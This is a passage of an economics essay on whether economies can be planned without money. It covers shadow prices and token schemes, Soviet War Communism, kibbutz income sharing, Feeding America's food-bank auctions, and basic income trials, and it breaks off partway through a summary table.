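The best reply to Hayek from advocates of planning without money is that planners could publish the shadow prices. A baker who saw that electricity had a low shadow price today and flour a high one could change what they baked without having to explain it to the planners. This would let people use local knowledge that the planners never have.

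Some defenders of planning also point out that companies as large as Walmart already plan internally. This is good evidence that big plans are manageable, but Walmart buys and sells at prices that form partly outside the company. A planner for the whole economy would have no outside prices to consult.

#### Incentives to tell the truth

Dapprich and Greenwood concede that their approach does not explain why people would use the information well. If the clothing managers in the worked example claimed that a lot takes 2.5 MWh instead of 2, the planner would order 30 lots of clothing and 25 of furniture, worth 190 points instead of 200, and the managers would have 15 MWh to spare. A faster computer would not prevent this, because the planner would still be using the false figure.

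An electricity meter would expose this lie, but a manager who knows a better method and keeps quiet about it is much harder to catch. Market firms have the same problem with their own managers, although a rival that finds the better method can take their customers. Dapprich and Greenwood suggest that planners could reward good ideas with extra consumer goods or rely on social norms.

#### Products that don't exist yet

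Boettke and Candela, in Lambert, Fegley and colleagues (2023), *Reply and counter-reply*, object that planners can't track changing tastes. Dapprich and Greenwood answer that token prices change with demand. Machine learning could also forecast demand from past purchases. The objection therefore seems answerable for existing goods, but it is harder to answer for new products, because nobody can spend a token on something that isn't in the shops.

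The economist Robert Murphy argued that planners would have to consider an infinite number of possible products, including holidays on Mars. Cottrell and colleagues replied that markets don't do this either, since there are only so many entrepreneurs, and each can consider only so many ideas. That seems right, but markets and planning differ in who decides which ideas to try. An inventor turned down by one investor can go to another, which may not be possible when a single planning board decides. A planned economy could have several independent boards, but someone would still have to decide how to divide resources among them.

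Martinelli argues that planning would fail even with excellent AI, because no AI could replace entrepreneurs. A speed camera reacts to its surroundings, and a chess program can also choose how to pursue a goal, but only people set themselves new goals, as entrepreneurs do all the time.

This argument depends on Martinelli's assumption that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle. Anyone who expects machines to do all the work, as Musk does, rejects that assumption. The argument also doesn't show that people in a planned economy would stop having ideas. Martinelli also sets a very high standard by requiring planners to give each of 1,000 townspeople the exact car that person would have bought in a free market, where people who can't afford a car get none.

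#### What computers can't calculate

Megger (2025), in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, defends the Austrian side but gives up part of Mises's case. Megger accepts that Mises put too much weight on a common unit such as money, because an algorithm doesn't need one to work out what a set of resources can produce. In Megger's view, the real problem is adapting to local and unpredictable conditions, which isn't a calculation.

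Megger's reason is that economic goods depend on what people think of them. The same computer can be a toy to one person and a tool to another, and people often can't explain what they want. Everyone can order soup, for example, though nobody can define it precisely. This example is less persuasive now that AI models can also produce sensible text about soup without a definition. The stronger point is that people sometimes don't know what they want until they have to choose, so no planner could collect their preferences beforehand. Token prices would reveal some of these choices, but only after people have made them, as market prices do.

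*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) goes further and proves that a general version of the calculation problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every economy and every goal, whether some way of allocating resources would achieve the goal. This doesn't show that planning a particular economy is impossible, because a planner needs only a good enough answer for that economy. Similarly, no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but programmers can easily tell for many of the programs they write.

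### Abolishing money and abolishing prices

"Planning without money" can mean several different things:

| System | What shoppers pay with | How producers choose materials and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Market economy | Money | Market prices |
| Lange's socialism | Money | Prices that a state board adjusts |
| Dapprich's model | Tokens that shops cancel | Shadow prices |
| Samothrakis's plan | Nothing for necessities, money for the rest | Physical quantities |
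| Fresco's resource-based economy | Nothing | Physical surveys |

Mises's argument is most damaging to Fresco's proposal, which has neither money nor any other common measure of cost. Planners could learn from a survey how much copper the world has, but not whether to use it for wiring homes or making motors. Dapprich's model has prices but no money, and planners could use it to make that choice if the data are good.

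Planners' decisions imply prices even if the planners refuse to calculate them. Suppose the planner in the example chooses 20 lots of clothing and 30 of furniture. This uses every robot-hour, and giving up one lot of furniture would have allowed two more lots of clothing. The choice therefore makes sense only if a lot of furniture is worth two lots of clothing. If the planner writes this ratio down, other people can see it and object.

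Tokens would also differ from money in that nobody could lend them, save up a fortune in them or use them to buy a factory. But people couldn't pay each other with them, so they might start using something else as money, as prisoners have done with cigarettes. If the planner tried to prevent this by letting people transfer tokens, the tokens would become money.

Abolishing money wouldn't necessarily abolish wage labour. The simulation gave everyone the same number of tokens, but Dapprich thinks that in general people who work more should receive more. If people needed those tokens to eat, they would still be doing wage labour. If robots did all the work, there would be no working hours to reward, and the planner would have to hand out tokens unconditionally, much like a basic income.

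## Records of communities and organisations that gave up money

People in real economies can hide grain from planners or leave for better-paid jobs, which nobody in Dapprich's simulation could do. The best records of attempts to do without money come from Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, the Israeli kibbutz, and a network of American food banks.

### Soviet War Communism, 1918 to 1921

The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in October 1917 and were fighting a civil war by the following summer. Their economic policy over the next three years, which historians call War Communism, remains the largest attempt to run an industrial country without money.

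The state began in May 1918 by giving its food commissariat the power to seize grain, and armed detachments of workers went to the villages to collect it. From January 1919 officials worked out how much grain the army and the cities needed and divided the total among the provinces, which divided their quotas among villages. The state promised manufactured goods in return but had few to send. It also banned most private trade. It nationalised large factories in June 1918 and, in November 1920, even workshops that had an engine and more than five workers.

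The state sector gradually stopped using money. Factories recorded supplies to one another as bookkeeping entries instead of paying for them, and the government closed the state bank in January 1920. By early 1921 workers received more than nine-tenths of their pay in kind, mostly as food. Children's meals had become free in 1919, and over the winter of 1920–21 the government stopped charging for rations, fuel and rent.

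Although these goods were free, most people still had to work in order to eat. Cities sorted residents into ration classes, with heavy manual workers at the top and former employers at the bottom, and the government conscripted labour. War Communism therefore did not test whether an economy could provide subsistence without requiring work.

Soviet planners had no prices to use in allocating scarce fuel and metal, so they ranked factories by urgency. Every office lobbied to get its own factories onto the priority list, which grew until it no longer distinguished urgent factories from ordinary ones. In 1920 economists looked for a unit to replace the rouble. Some proposed hours of labour and others a unit of energy. The attempt to do without money ended before they agreed on one.

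#### What happened to output and the rouble

In 1921 large-scale industry produced about a fifth of its 1913 output. Coal production had fallen from 29 million tonnes to 9 million. The grain harvest was under 40 million tonnes in 1921, a drought year, compared with about 80 million in 1913, an unusually good year. Petrograd lost about two-thirds of its people, many of whom went to villages where there was food. The famine of 1921–22 killed roughly five million.

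The Soviet government covered much of its spending by printing notes. In January 1921 prices were about 17,000 times their 1913 level, and 1.2 trillion roubles were in circulation. These notes could buy what 70 million roubles had bought in 1913, or about 4 per cent of what the 1.6 billion roubles in circulation before the war could buy. Some Bolsheviks welcomed this, including the party economist Yevgeni Preobrazhensky, who praised the printing press as a weapon against the old order.

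The grain quotas also gave peasants a reason to grow less. Suppose a family needs one tonne of grain a year for food and seed, and could harvest one and a half. If the state takes everything above the family's needs, the family gains nothing from the extra half tonne and may as well leave some land unsown. If the state instead announces before sowing that it will take a tax of 0.2 tonnes, a family that grows the full amount has 0.3 tonnes left to sell after tax.

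In March 1921, after strikes in Petrograd, a peasant rising in Tambov province and a mutiny at the Kronstadt naval base, the Soviet government replaced the requisition quotas with a lower tax in kind and let peasants sell the rest of their produce. It soon leased out small factories, reopened a state bank and, in 1922, began issuing a stable currency. Farm and factory output were back near their 1913 levels by about 1926.

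#### Doctrine or emergency

Historians disagree about whether the Bolsheviks were building communism or improvising to survive. If they were improvising, the collapse is better evidence of the effects of war than of the effects of giving up money.

The Cambridge economist Maurice Dobb argued that the Bolsheviks were improvising when they adopted War Communism. In 1921 Lenin also called the policy a makeshift that war and ruin had forced on the government. There is good evidence for this. The tsar's ministers had already set grain quotas in 1916, and the Provisional Government had declared a state monopoly of grain in 1917, though neither wanted to abolish money. For long periods the Bolsheviks were cut off from Ukraine's grain, the Donbas's coal and Baku's oil while feeding an army of several million. In the spring of 1918, before the civil war spread, Lenin was defending piece rates and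 high salaries for managers.

The American economist Paul Craig Roberts argued in 1970 that the Bolsheviks were following Marxist doctrine. Their 1919 party programme promised to prepare for the abolition of money. In early 1920 the leadership rejected Trotsky's proposal to replace requisitioning with a tax. Free rations, free rent and the nationalisation of small workshops came in the winter of 1920–21, after the last large White army had left Crimea. Later in 1921 Lenin admitted that the party had been wrong to try to go straight to communist production and distribution.

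Each side seems right about some of the measures. Requisitioning began as an emergency policy, while the late measures look much more like doctrine. The emergency played a part in the late measures too, because the rouble had lost so much value that collecting rent was hardly worth the clerks' time. This is the same reason for not charging as in Mandel's example of Scottish water, though the circumstances were much worse.

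The illegal grain market is better evidence about money than the fall in output is. Traders known as bagmen carried flour into the cities on trains, past armed guards. In October 1919 Lenin wrote that city workers got only about half of their grain from the state, and the rest from profiteers who charged roughly ten times as much. The bagmen faced the same war, blockade and broken railways as the food commissariat, so these conditions can't fully explain why the state fed the cities so badly. But the comparison is limited, because the bagmen sold to whoever could pay and the army depended on the requisitions.

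People also kept buying and selling after the government had made the rouble unusable, often using salt or flour as money.

### The kibbutz

A kibbutz is a voluntary community whose members own its land, homes and factories in common. Young socialist immigrants from eastern Europe founded the first, Degania, in 1910. By 1995 there were 268, with about 120,000 members, or 2.6 per cent of Israel's Jewish population (Abramitzky, 2007, *The Limits of Equality*).

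Traditional kibbutzim paid no wages. All income went into a common pool, including the salaries of members who worked elsewhere, and every member had an equal claim on it. Members ate for free in a communal dining hall, and the kibbutz provided medical care, childcare, schooling and retirement. At first the kibbutz also chose members' clothes and household goods. Abramitzky finds that by the end of the 1920s kibbutzim were setting budgets for categories such as clothing and letting members choose within them.

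The kibbutz dealt with the outside world as an ordinary business. It sold oranges, food products and machinery for money, bought tractors and borrowed from banks. It could compare costs at market prices, so Mises's objection hardly applied to it. The kibbutz is a test of whether people will work and share without wages, but it provides little evidence about how to plan an economy.

#### Sharing as insurance

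Abramitzky treats equal sharing as a form of insurance. Young people who don't know which of them will fall ill or turn out to be gifted engineers all gain from agreeing to share. In the early years, malaria could keep half of a settlement's workers in bed.

A kibbutz's agreement to share income equally becomes harder to keep once members know how much they could earn elsewhere. Suppose half the members could earn 120 a year in Tel Aviv and the other half only 60. If they all produce as much in the kibbutz as they could earn in the city, an equal share is 90, and the high earners leave. Now suppose the common land and factories bring in another 40 per member, which anyone who leaves will lose. An equal share is then 130, and nobody gains by leaving. If a crisis cuts that 40 to 20, the equal share falls to 110 and the high earners start to leave. The kibbutz can keep them by paying them 120,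 which leaves 100 for everyone else.

Common property helped to hold kibbutzim together because members had little to take with them if they left. They didn't own their homes, couldn't save without cash, and had parents with nothing to leave them. Most kibbutzim also discouraged university study for decades, and were particularly unwilling to pay for subjects like law that would be useful elsewhere.

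In a sample that links the 1983 and 1995 censuses, 343 of 1,577 kibbutz members had moved out by 1995. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2008) reports that the most productive members were the most likely to leave. More educated people also tend to leave other villages for the city, but the pattern was stronger in kibbutzim. Before joining, newcomers had earned about 20 per cent less than Israelis who didn't join. Kibbutzim responded by screening applicants and making them live there for a year or two before members voted on whether to admit them.

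#### Why members worked

Equal shares gave kibbutz members almost no financial reason to work hard, and kibbutzim rarely expelled anyone. Even so, in all four censuses between 1961 and 1995, members worked longer hours than Israeli Jews in cities and in other rural areas.

In the kibbutzim, social pressure provided much of the incentive to work that a wage would have provided. Members lived, worked and ate with the same few hundred people, so everyone knew who was slacking. A veteran of Degania remembered that nobody scolded one shirker, but people treated him so coldly at dinner that he had gone by the next day. Kibbutzim also gave their best workers prestige by choosing them as secretary or farm manager.

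Neighbours can observe the hours someone works more easily than the quality of the work. In surveys from the early 2000s, members of equal-sharing kibbutzim rated their community's work ethic lower than members of reformed ones did, even when the kibbutzim were about equally wealthy. They rated its social life higher. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of output, but school results also suggest that equal sharing weakened effort. When kibbutzim began to link income to earnings, their teenagers got better grades and dropped out less, presumably because education now led to higher income.

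Gossip and cold dinners won't work in a city of a million people. Abramitzky found that larger kibbutzim were no less likely to keep equal sharing, but the largest had only a little over a thousand members. Joining was also voluntary, and most Israelis never did. Kibbutzim held just over 5 per cent of Israel's Jewish population in 1952, and their share has fallen since.

#### The debt crisis and the reforms

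Kibbutzim borrowed heavily in the early 1980s, when high inflation was reducing the real value of debt. In 1985 the government stopped the inflation and raised interest rates, and many kibbutzim could no longer repay their loans. The technology boom of the 1990s then raised the salaries that skilled members could earn elsewhere. State support had also declined, and fewer members believed in socialism.

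The crisis produced something close to a natural experiment, since some kibbutzim suddenly became much poorer than others and new rules stopped them from borrowing from one another. Abramitzky compared them and found that the wealthier ones kept more equality and lost fewer members. Kibbutzim from the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep full sharing, but wealth explained more of the differences than ideology did. A review of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* cautions that the data on who left cover only 1983 to 1995, a short and unusual part of a long history.

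Most kibbutzim moved to a "renewed" model, in which members keep part of their own earnings and pay the rest into a safety net for poorer members. By the start of 2010, 192 had done so, according to The Forward's *The Kibbutz at 100*. Estimates of how many remain communal vary with the definition. One strict count found that only 15 per cent of kibbutzim shared equally in 2004, while a Haifa University survey quoted by the Jerusalem Institute classed 29 per cent as communal around 2013.

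The number of communal kibbutzim has continued to fall. In *Communal and Integrated Kibbutzim*, a Hebrew-language survey from the University of Haifa, Getz and Goldemberg (2025) counted 41 at the end of 2019 and 34 at the end of 2024. Four of the 34 were "integrated", meaning that veterans kept the old arrangements while new members joined on renewed terms. A year later Getz and Goldemberg (2026) found 26 communal kibbutzim and seven integrated ones, together 12.5 per cent of all kibbutzim. Four of these had already decided to become renewed kibbutzim.

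Even the communal kibbutzim now charge members for some things. At the end of 2024, about 60 per cent charged for electricity and a similar share for dining-hall meals, but only 15 per cent charged for water. Members receive a larger personal budget in exchange, so they have a reason to switch off the air conditioner but are no poorer on average. In 2010, 18 communal kibbutzim also paid members for extra duties, such as working on the Sabbath.

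In Abramitzky's model, equal sharing is easier for a community that owns very productive machines. In the worked example, the high earners stay if the common property brings in more than 30 per member, so a kibbutz whose robots earned 300 per member could share everything equally and lose nobody. If AI also cut salaries in Tel Aviv, members would have even less reason to leave. But this would not help outsiders, who own no robots and whom the members might not want to admit.

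### Feeding America's auctions

The charity Feeding America supplies about 200 regional food banks across the United States, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. Much of its food comes from manufacturers and shops with more than they can sell. In 2004 it had about 250 million pounds (113,000 tonnes) of this food to hand out as it saw fit.

Until 2005, Feeding America used a queue to distribute donated food. It gave each food bank a score based mainly on the number of poor people in its area, and offered the next truckload to the bank that had received the least relative to its score. The bank had four to six hours to accept, and paid for the transport. A refused load still counted against the bank, because donors wanted their warehouses cleared and Feeding America needed a bank to accept the food.

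The queue allocated food to food banks roughly in proportion to need, as it was meant to. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) reports that a food bank with 1 per cent more need received 1.01 per cent more food. Canice Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, helped to design the system that replaced the queue.

But the queue didn't account for the food that banks already had. They got about three-quarters of their food from other sources, and Feeding America didn't know what was on their shelves. It offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Some food also spoiled while one bank after another considered an offer. Hayek thought planners would lack scattered knowledge such as what each bank had in stock, and Feeding America's planners lacked it even though they meant well and had only 200 clients.

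#### How the shares work

Food banks in rich areas can raise more money than those in poor areas and would have outbid them if the auctions had used dollars. The designers therefore invented a currency called shares, which can only be spent on food in Feeding America's auctions. Many food-bank directors disliked the idea. One of them, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank."

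Food banks receive shares according to need. A 2015 draft of Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* sets out a formula in which a person below the poverty line counts about three times as much as someone a little above it, and nearly fifteen times as much as someone better off.

Auctions take place twice a day on weekdays. Each food bank submits a sealed bid for any truckload it wants, and the highest bidder spends the shares it bid. At midnight the system uses the same formula to redistribute all the shares spent that day. If food banks spend 100,000 shares on Monday, a bank with 2 per cent of national need receives 2,000 that night, whether or not it bought anything. Prendergast recalls that one director was delighted to realise that if Los Angeles spent a huge number of shares on frozen chicken, the other food banks would get most of them that night.

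Other rules deal with particular problems:

- **Saving.** Shares keep their value, so a bank with full shelves can wait until it needs something.
- **Credit.** Smaller food banks can borrow shares without interest to bid for popular loads, and repay with at least half of their later allocations. From 2008 to 2011 about 11 per cent of winning bids used credit.
- **Joint bids.** Several small banks can split a truckload that none of them could use alone.
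- **Negative prices.** A bank can bid as low as −2,000 shares, which means that it receives shares for collecting a load that nobody wants. It can then spend them on something better.
- **Reselling.** A bank with too much yogurt can auction it to the others.

Negative prices get food banks to take unwanted food, as the old penalty for refusing it did, but food banks now take it voluntarily, much as buyers take surplus power on European electricity markets at noon.

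Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (November 2025) describes a Missouri food bank's morning of bidding. The bank won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares. It also wanted baby formula, which was scarce because of a government shutdown, but a New York food bank bid 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri bank had in its account. The auction could not increase the supply of formula, but it could send what there was to a bank willing to give up many other truckloads for it.

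#### What the shares revealed

Prices differed surprisingly widely. The queue had counted every pound of food equally, but in the auctions one pound of cereal sold for as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because most food banks already had plenty of produce and cereal keeps for months. The designers had also expected a share to buy about one pound of food on average, but it bought about six.

Food banks then made very different choices. Those with good local donors saved their shares for cereal and pasta, while those with little food bought low-priced loads in bulk. Prendergast found that the second group received 66 per cent more of the cheaper food and 10 per cent more of the expensive food than under the old system, because the first group often left shares unspent. Arnold, the socialist who had been sceptical, became one of the keenest buyers of low-priced loads.

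The final version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) reports that the change raised the value of the food to food banks by an estimated 21 per cent, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million in transport. Small food banks obtained 72 per cent more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Food donations rose by more than 100 million pounds.

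The extra 100 million pounds is the most striking of these results and the hardest to attribute to the auctions. Both food banks and donors had reasons to offer more, since food banks could now resell their surpluses and donors could clear their warehouses faster. In the first seven months the system handled 192 million pounds, compared with about 140 million in a normal year, and 12 million of the extra came from food banks reselling. But Prendergast warned in 2015 that it was difficult to prove what had caused the longer rise, because the total amount of food passing through Feeding America doubled over the same decade. The volume auctioned also fell from 359 million pounds in 2008 to 291 million in 2012.

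#### Altmann's estimates

Sam Altmann, an economist at Queen Mary University of London who had no part in the design, made a separate estimate in *Choice by Design*, using records of 26,617 auctions between 2014 and 2017, including losing bids. A bank that wins a load of pasta usually stops bidding for pasta for a while, so its bids suggest what it has in stock. Altmann used the bids to estimate what each bank needed and when, then simulated how the same banks would have fared under the old queue.

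The auctions improved on the queue by as much as giving Feeding America 32.7 per cent more food would have, enough for another 35,100 people a day. On average 88 per cent of food banks were better off, and none was worse off by a statistically significant amount. Under the queue, banks were about three times as willing to accept whatever they were offered, because they didn't know when the next offer would arrive, and they took food that another bank needed more.

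About 36 per cent of the gain came from letting banks show how badly they wanted a load, and 48 per cent came from offering many loads at once instead of one at a time. An organisation that dislikes auctions might therefore get some of the benefit without them by showing its members everything available that day. Altmann didn't test that, because even the simulations with many loads at once used bids.

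The size of the gain is uncertain. Altmann estimated it at 17.1 per cent in an earlier draft. Prendergast's estimates have ranged from nearly 100 per cent in the summary of a talk to 25 per cent in Chicago Booth's *Market Forces Can Help Fill Food Banks* and 21 per cent in the published paper. All the estimates are positive, which is fairly reassuring, but they measure how much food banks wanted the food, based on their bids. The studies did not measure whether hungry people ate better.

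Discount shops now buy much of the surplus that manufacturers used to give away, so the quality of donations has fallen and some of the richer food banks have almost stopped bidding in Feeding America's auctions. In 2014, a quarter of loads sold at negative prices. Fresh produce spoils too quickly to wait for an auction, so by 2015 Feeding America had decided to give it to whichever food bank could collect it fastest.

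### Comparing the three cases

The three cases answer different parts of the question about wages and money.

| | Living without earning | Who did the work | What replaced money |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Communism | Rarely, since rations depended on work and class | Workers paid in kind, conscripts, and peasants under quotas | Rations, quotas and an illegal market |
| Kibbutz | Members did, under strong pressure to work | Members without wages | Free supply and allowances inside, money outside |
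| Feeding America | Food is free to the hungry but covers part of their needs | Waged workers and volunteers | Tokens that food banks receive by need |

Prices in an ordinary market show how much people want something compared with other things, but they also limit what poor people can have. Feeding America separated these effects. Its food was already free and nobody earned shares by working, but using prices still helped it find out where potatoes weren't needed. How much each food bank could spend continued to depend on need. The communal kibbutzim that charge for electricity out of an equal budget do something similar on a smaller scale.

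This is the best real-world support for token schemes such as Dapprich's, and it counts against Fresco's plan to match surveys of needs with surveys of resources. Feeding America's queue was much like that plan, with a good measure of need and no measure of preference. But the bidders were about 200 professional buyers who expected to keep bidding for years, and so much food arrived that a food bank that lost one day could try again the next. Prendergast thinks both conditions helped, though neither would hold for a family that needs a flat by the end of the month.

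Shares also played no part in producing the food. Companies made it for profit, paid their workers in dollars and gave away the surplus, while the food banks paid for lorries with real money. The Feeding America case is evidence that tokens can distribute truckloads of food well, but not that a cereal factory could use them to decide how much to produce.

None of the three cases was an experiment with a comparison group, unlike randomised trials of cash payments. We can't observe how Russia would have fared in 1919 with markets and the same war. The kibbutz evidence is stronger, because it compares more than 200 communities that the debt crisis hit unequally, but the people in them had chosen to join or to stay. Feeding America's gain was measured against its own past and a simulated queue. The three cases can't show whether every moneyless economy would fail, or whether the food banks' success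 would carry over to a whole country.

None of these groups had abundant machines either. Russia was short of nearly everything, and kibbutz members worked longer hours than their neighbours. The kibbutz used gossip to get people to work, and the Bolsheviks used conscription. Machines that did most of the work would remove much of that difficulty. They would not have helped with Idaho's potatoes, which were already plentiful but were sent to the wrong warehouse.

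## Experiments with income that does not depend on work

Kibbutz members' living did not depend on their work, but their neighbours could see whether they worked. Over the past decade, researchers have tested what people do when they receive money every month and nobody checks whether they work. A country could guarantee everyone a living sooner if most recipients kept working, because it would not have to wait until machines had taken over almost every job.

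The Basic Income Earth Network, an association of researchers and campaigners, defines a basic income as a payment that is periodic, in cash, individual, universal and unconditional (Prochazka 2026, *How basic income became impossible to ignore*). Few experiments meet all five criteria, mainly because few have enough funding to pay everyone.

Economists expect a basic income to reduce work somewhat. The payment doesn't shrink as earnings rise, so an extra hour of work pays as much as before, but people tend to want more free time when they have more money. The trials mostly try to measure the size of this income effect.

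### Trials in Finland, the United States and Germany

On 1 January 2017, Finland began paying 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years. They didn't have to look for work and could keep the money if they found a job. The payment replaced an unemployment benefit of the same size, so recipients gained financially only if they found work. In *Removing welfare traps* (2022), Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen calculate that recipients who took full-time work lost 23 percentage points less of their pay to taxes and withdrawn benefits. On a job paying €2,000 a month, that is worth €460 a month.

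Finland's basic income trial did not detectably change the number of days recipients worked in the first year. Most also kept using the job centres' services, although they no longer had to. VATT's *The Finnish basic income experiment*, from the government's economic research institute, points out that no realistic national policy could improve the incentive to work by as much as the trial did. In the second year recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, but the government had tightened the rules for ordinary benefits, which may explain the gap. The trial is good evidence that unemployed people don't need the threat of losing benefits to keep looking for work, but weak evidence about what people do with extra money, because recipients got none while they were unemployed.

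The OpenResearch study in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes, so the larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 per cent. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower, or about 5 per cent.

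Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar the household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, so an extra $950 a month left it roughly $680 better off.

Some advocates hope that a basic income would let people hold out for better jobs, study or start businesses. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and no significant rise in degrees or new businesses. Recipients worked less and spent most of the freed time on leisure. A finance minister might see that as a drawback, but Keynes would have considered it the purpose of getting richer.

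The fall in work grew during the three years but seemed to shrink near the end, when recipients knew the money was about to stop and were searching harder for jobs. A permanent payment might therefore reduce work by more.

*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people in Germany who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who did not. All were between 21 and 40, lived alone and were not unemployed at the start. Recipients were as likely to have a job as the others, but reported working about 1.3 hours a week less. About 3 per cent switched to part-time work, and a similar share took up training or education. The government lost around €90 a month in taxes and social contributions per recipient, or 7.5 per cent of the payment.

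The two trials differ less than their headlines suggest. The German trial had only 107 recipients, too few to rule out a fall in employment of up to 5 percentage points, and employment fell by 4.1 points in the American trial. Hours worked fell by about the same amount in both.

### Why American pilots seem to disagree

American cities and charities have run many smaller trials, and both sides of the argument cite them. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo by the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, reviews more than 40 and reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 per cent of programmes. Corinth and Mayhew's *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, identifies 30 randomised pilots that reported employment. Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage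 points across the 30, but fell by an average of 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients.

Results from small pilots are very noisy, and half of the 30 pilots had 151 recipients or fewer. If about half the people in a pilot of that size have jobs, chance alone will produce a gap of more than 11 percentage points between recipients and the comparison group about one time in twenty. The reported effects on employment ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, and much of that range is probably chance. On average, more than a third of participants dropped out of the surveys, and the largest pilot, in Los Angeles, lost 55 per cent of its original sample.

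Pilots that lack a comparison group can mislead. In the OpenResearch study, the share of recipients with a job rose from 58 to 72 per cent, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Without a comparison group, that rise could be mistaken for an effect of the payments, but the comparison group's share rose from 59 to 74 per cent because the economy was recovering from the pandemic. A count of programmes where work increased will include some increases caused by the wider economy rather than the payments.

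Corinth and Mayhew's average of the four largest pilots is also uncertain because it includes Los Angeles. But it is close to the OpenResearch result, which is based on much better data. Vivalt and colleagues also checked employers' records, which showed employment falling by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.3 in the surveys, so pilots that relied only on surveys may have missed part of the effect.

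### Lottery winners

No trial in a rich country has lasted long enough to resemble a lifelong income, but lottery winnings can. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, compared about 200,000 Swedish lottery players who won prizes of different sizes at random. Winners' earnings before tax fell at once by about 1.1 per cent of the prize per year and stayed lower for more than ten years. Someone who won a million kronor ($140,000) earned about 11,000 kronor a year less, or 5.5 per cent of average earnings. Most winners worked fewer hours and stayed with the same employer.

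One Swedish lottery pays some of its prizes monthly, for between 10 and 50 years. The smallest of these, 10,000 kronor a month, was worth about 70 per cent of the median Swede's disposable income in 2000, enough to live on modestly without working. Paid for 25 years, it has a present value of about 2.3 million kronor at the 2 per cent interest rate that Cesarini and colleagues use. If annual earnings fall by 1.1 per cent of that value, as estimated, the winner would earn about 26,000 kronor a year less, a fall of roughly 13 per cent.

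In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used tax records of American lottery winners from 1999 to 2016 and found that each extra $100 of wealth reduced yearly household earnings by $2.30, about twice the Swedish figure. When they converted the prizes into a yearly income, each extra dollar of that income lowered yearly earnings by about 50 cents. At that rate, a permanent income of $12,000 a year would reduce yearly earnings by about $6,000.

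Households in the lowest quarter of incomes reduced their earnings by $1.30 per $100 won, while those in the highest quarter reduced theirs by $3.10. This does not fit the assumption that a basic income would mainly tempt the low-paid out of work. Better-paid households have more earnings to give up, and perhaps more freedom to do so. But lottery players are not typical, and a winner's neighbours still go to work. If everyone had the money, staying at home might become more normal.

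### Whole villages and a whole state

*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in 295 villages in rural Kenya. In 44 of them, the charity GiveDirectly pays every adult $0.75 a day for 12 years. Adults in another 80 villages received the same daily payment for two years, those in 71 villages received about $500 each at the start, and those in the remaining 100 received nothing. The daily payment buys what $1.88 would buy in the United States, which is less than half the cost of a healthy diet, and adults also have to feed their children from it.

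After about two years, villagers who received payments were working as many hours in total as people in the villages without payments, but they did less farm work for wages and more work for themselves, mostly in small shops. In the villages with 12-year payments, the number of businesses outside farming rose by a quarter, and their profits nearly doubled. The two-year payments had smaller effects on business, although people in both groups had received about the same amount by then. People seem to invest more when they expect the money to last.

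Results in other poor countries are similar. A review of 72 programmes found that cash payments increased the amount people worked (abstract in Knight, 2026, *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*). A poor farmer may have needed only the money for a sewing machine or a stock of goods to start a business. GiveDirectly is now paying about $700 each to as many as 230,000 adults in Malawi. In one village, people used the money to open a food stall, a rest house and a cinema that charges 12 cents a ticket (Knight, 2026, *The World’s Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*). The economist Dennis Egger, who has studied the charity's earlier programmes, estimates that each dollar creates about $2.50 of local business over 30 months.

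That extra business depends on the money coming from abroad. If Malawi had taxed the same villages to pay for the programme, residents would have had no more to spend in total.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built from the state's oil revenue. *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work* (Peck, 2023) puts the dividend at around $2,000 a person, or an average of $3,900 a household. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. It found that the dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, but raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that some people work less, while others find jobs because everyone has more to spend. Consistent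 with this, employment did better in trades that sell locally, such as restaurants, than in those that sell to the rest of the world.

Another study, *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (2022), used year-to-year changes in the dividend and found that an extra $1,000 a person shrinks the labour market by 0.8 per cent. Women worked slightly fewer hours, while men were more likely to have a job in the months after the payment. If the effect grew in proportion, $12,000 a person would shrink the labour market by nearly 10 per cent, but nobody has observed a dividend near that size.

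The Marshall Islands, a small Pacific state, began a national payment of about $200 a quarter in late 2025. The programme is too new and too small to show much about how such payments affect work.

### What explains the differences

| | Recipients | Payment | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month in place of a benefit | 2 years | No detectable change in year one |
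| OpenResearch | 1,000 low-income adults | $1,000 a month | 3 years | About 5 per cent fewer hours |
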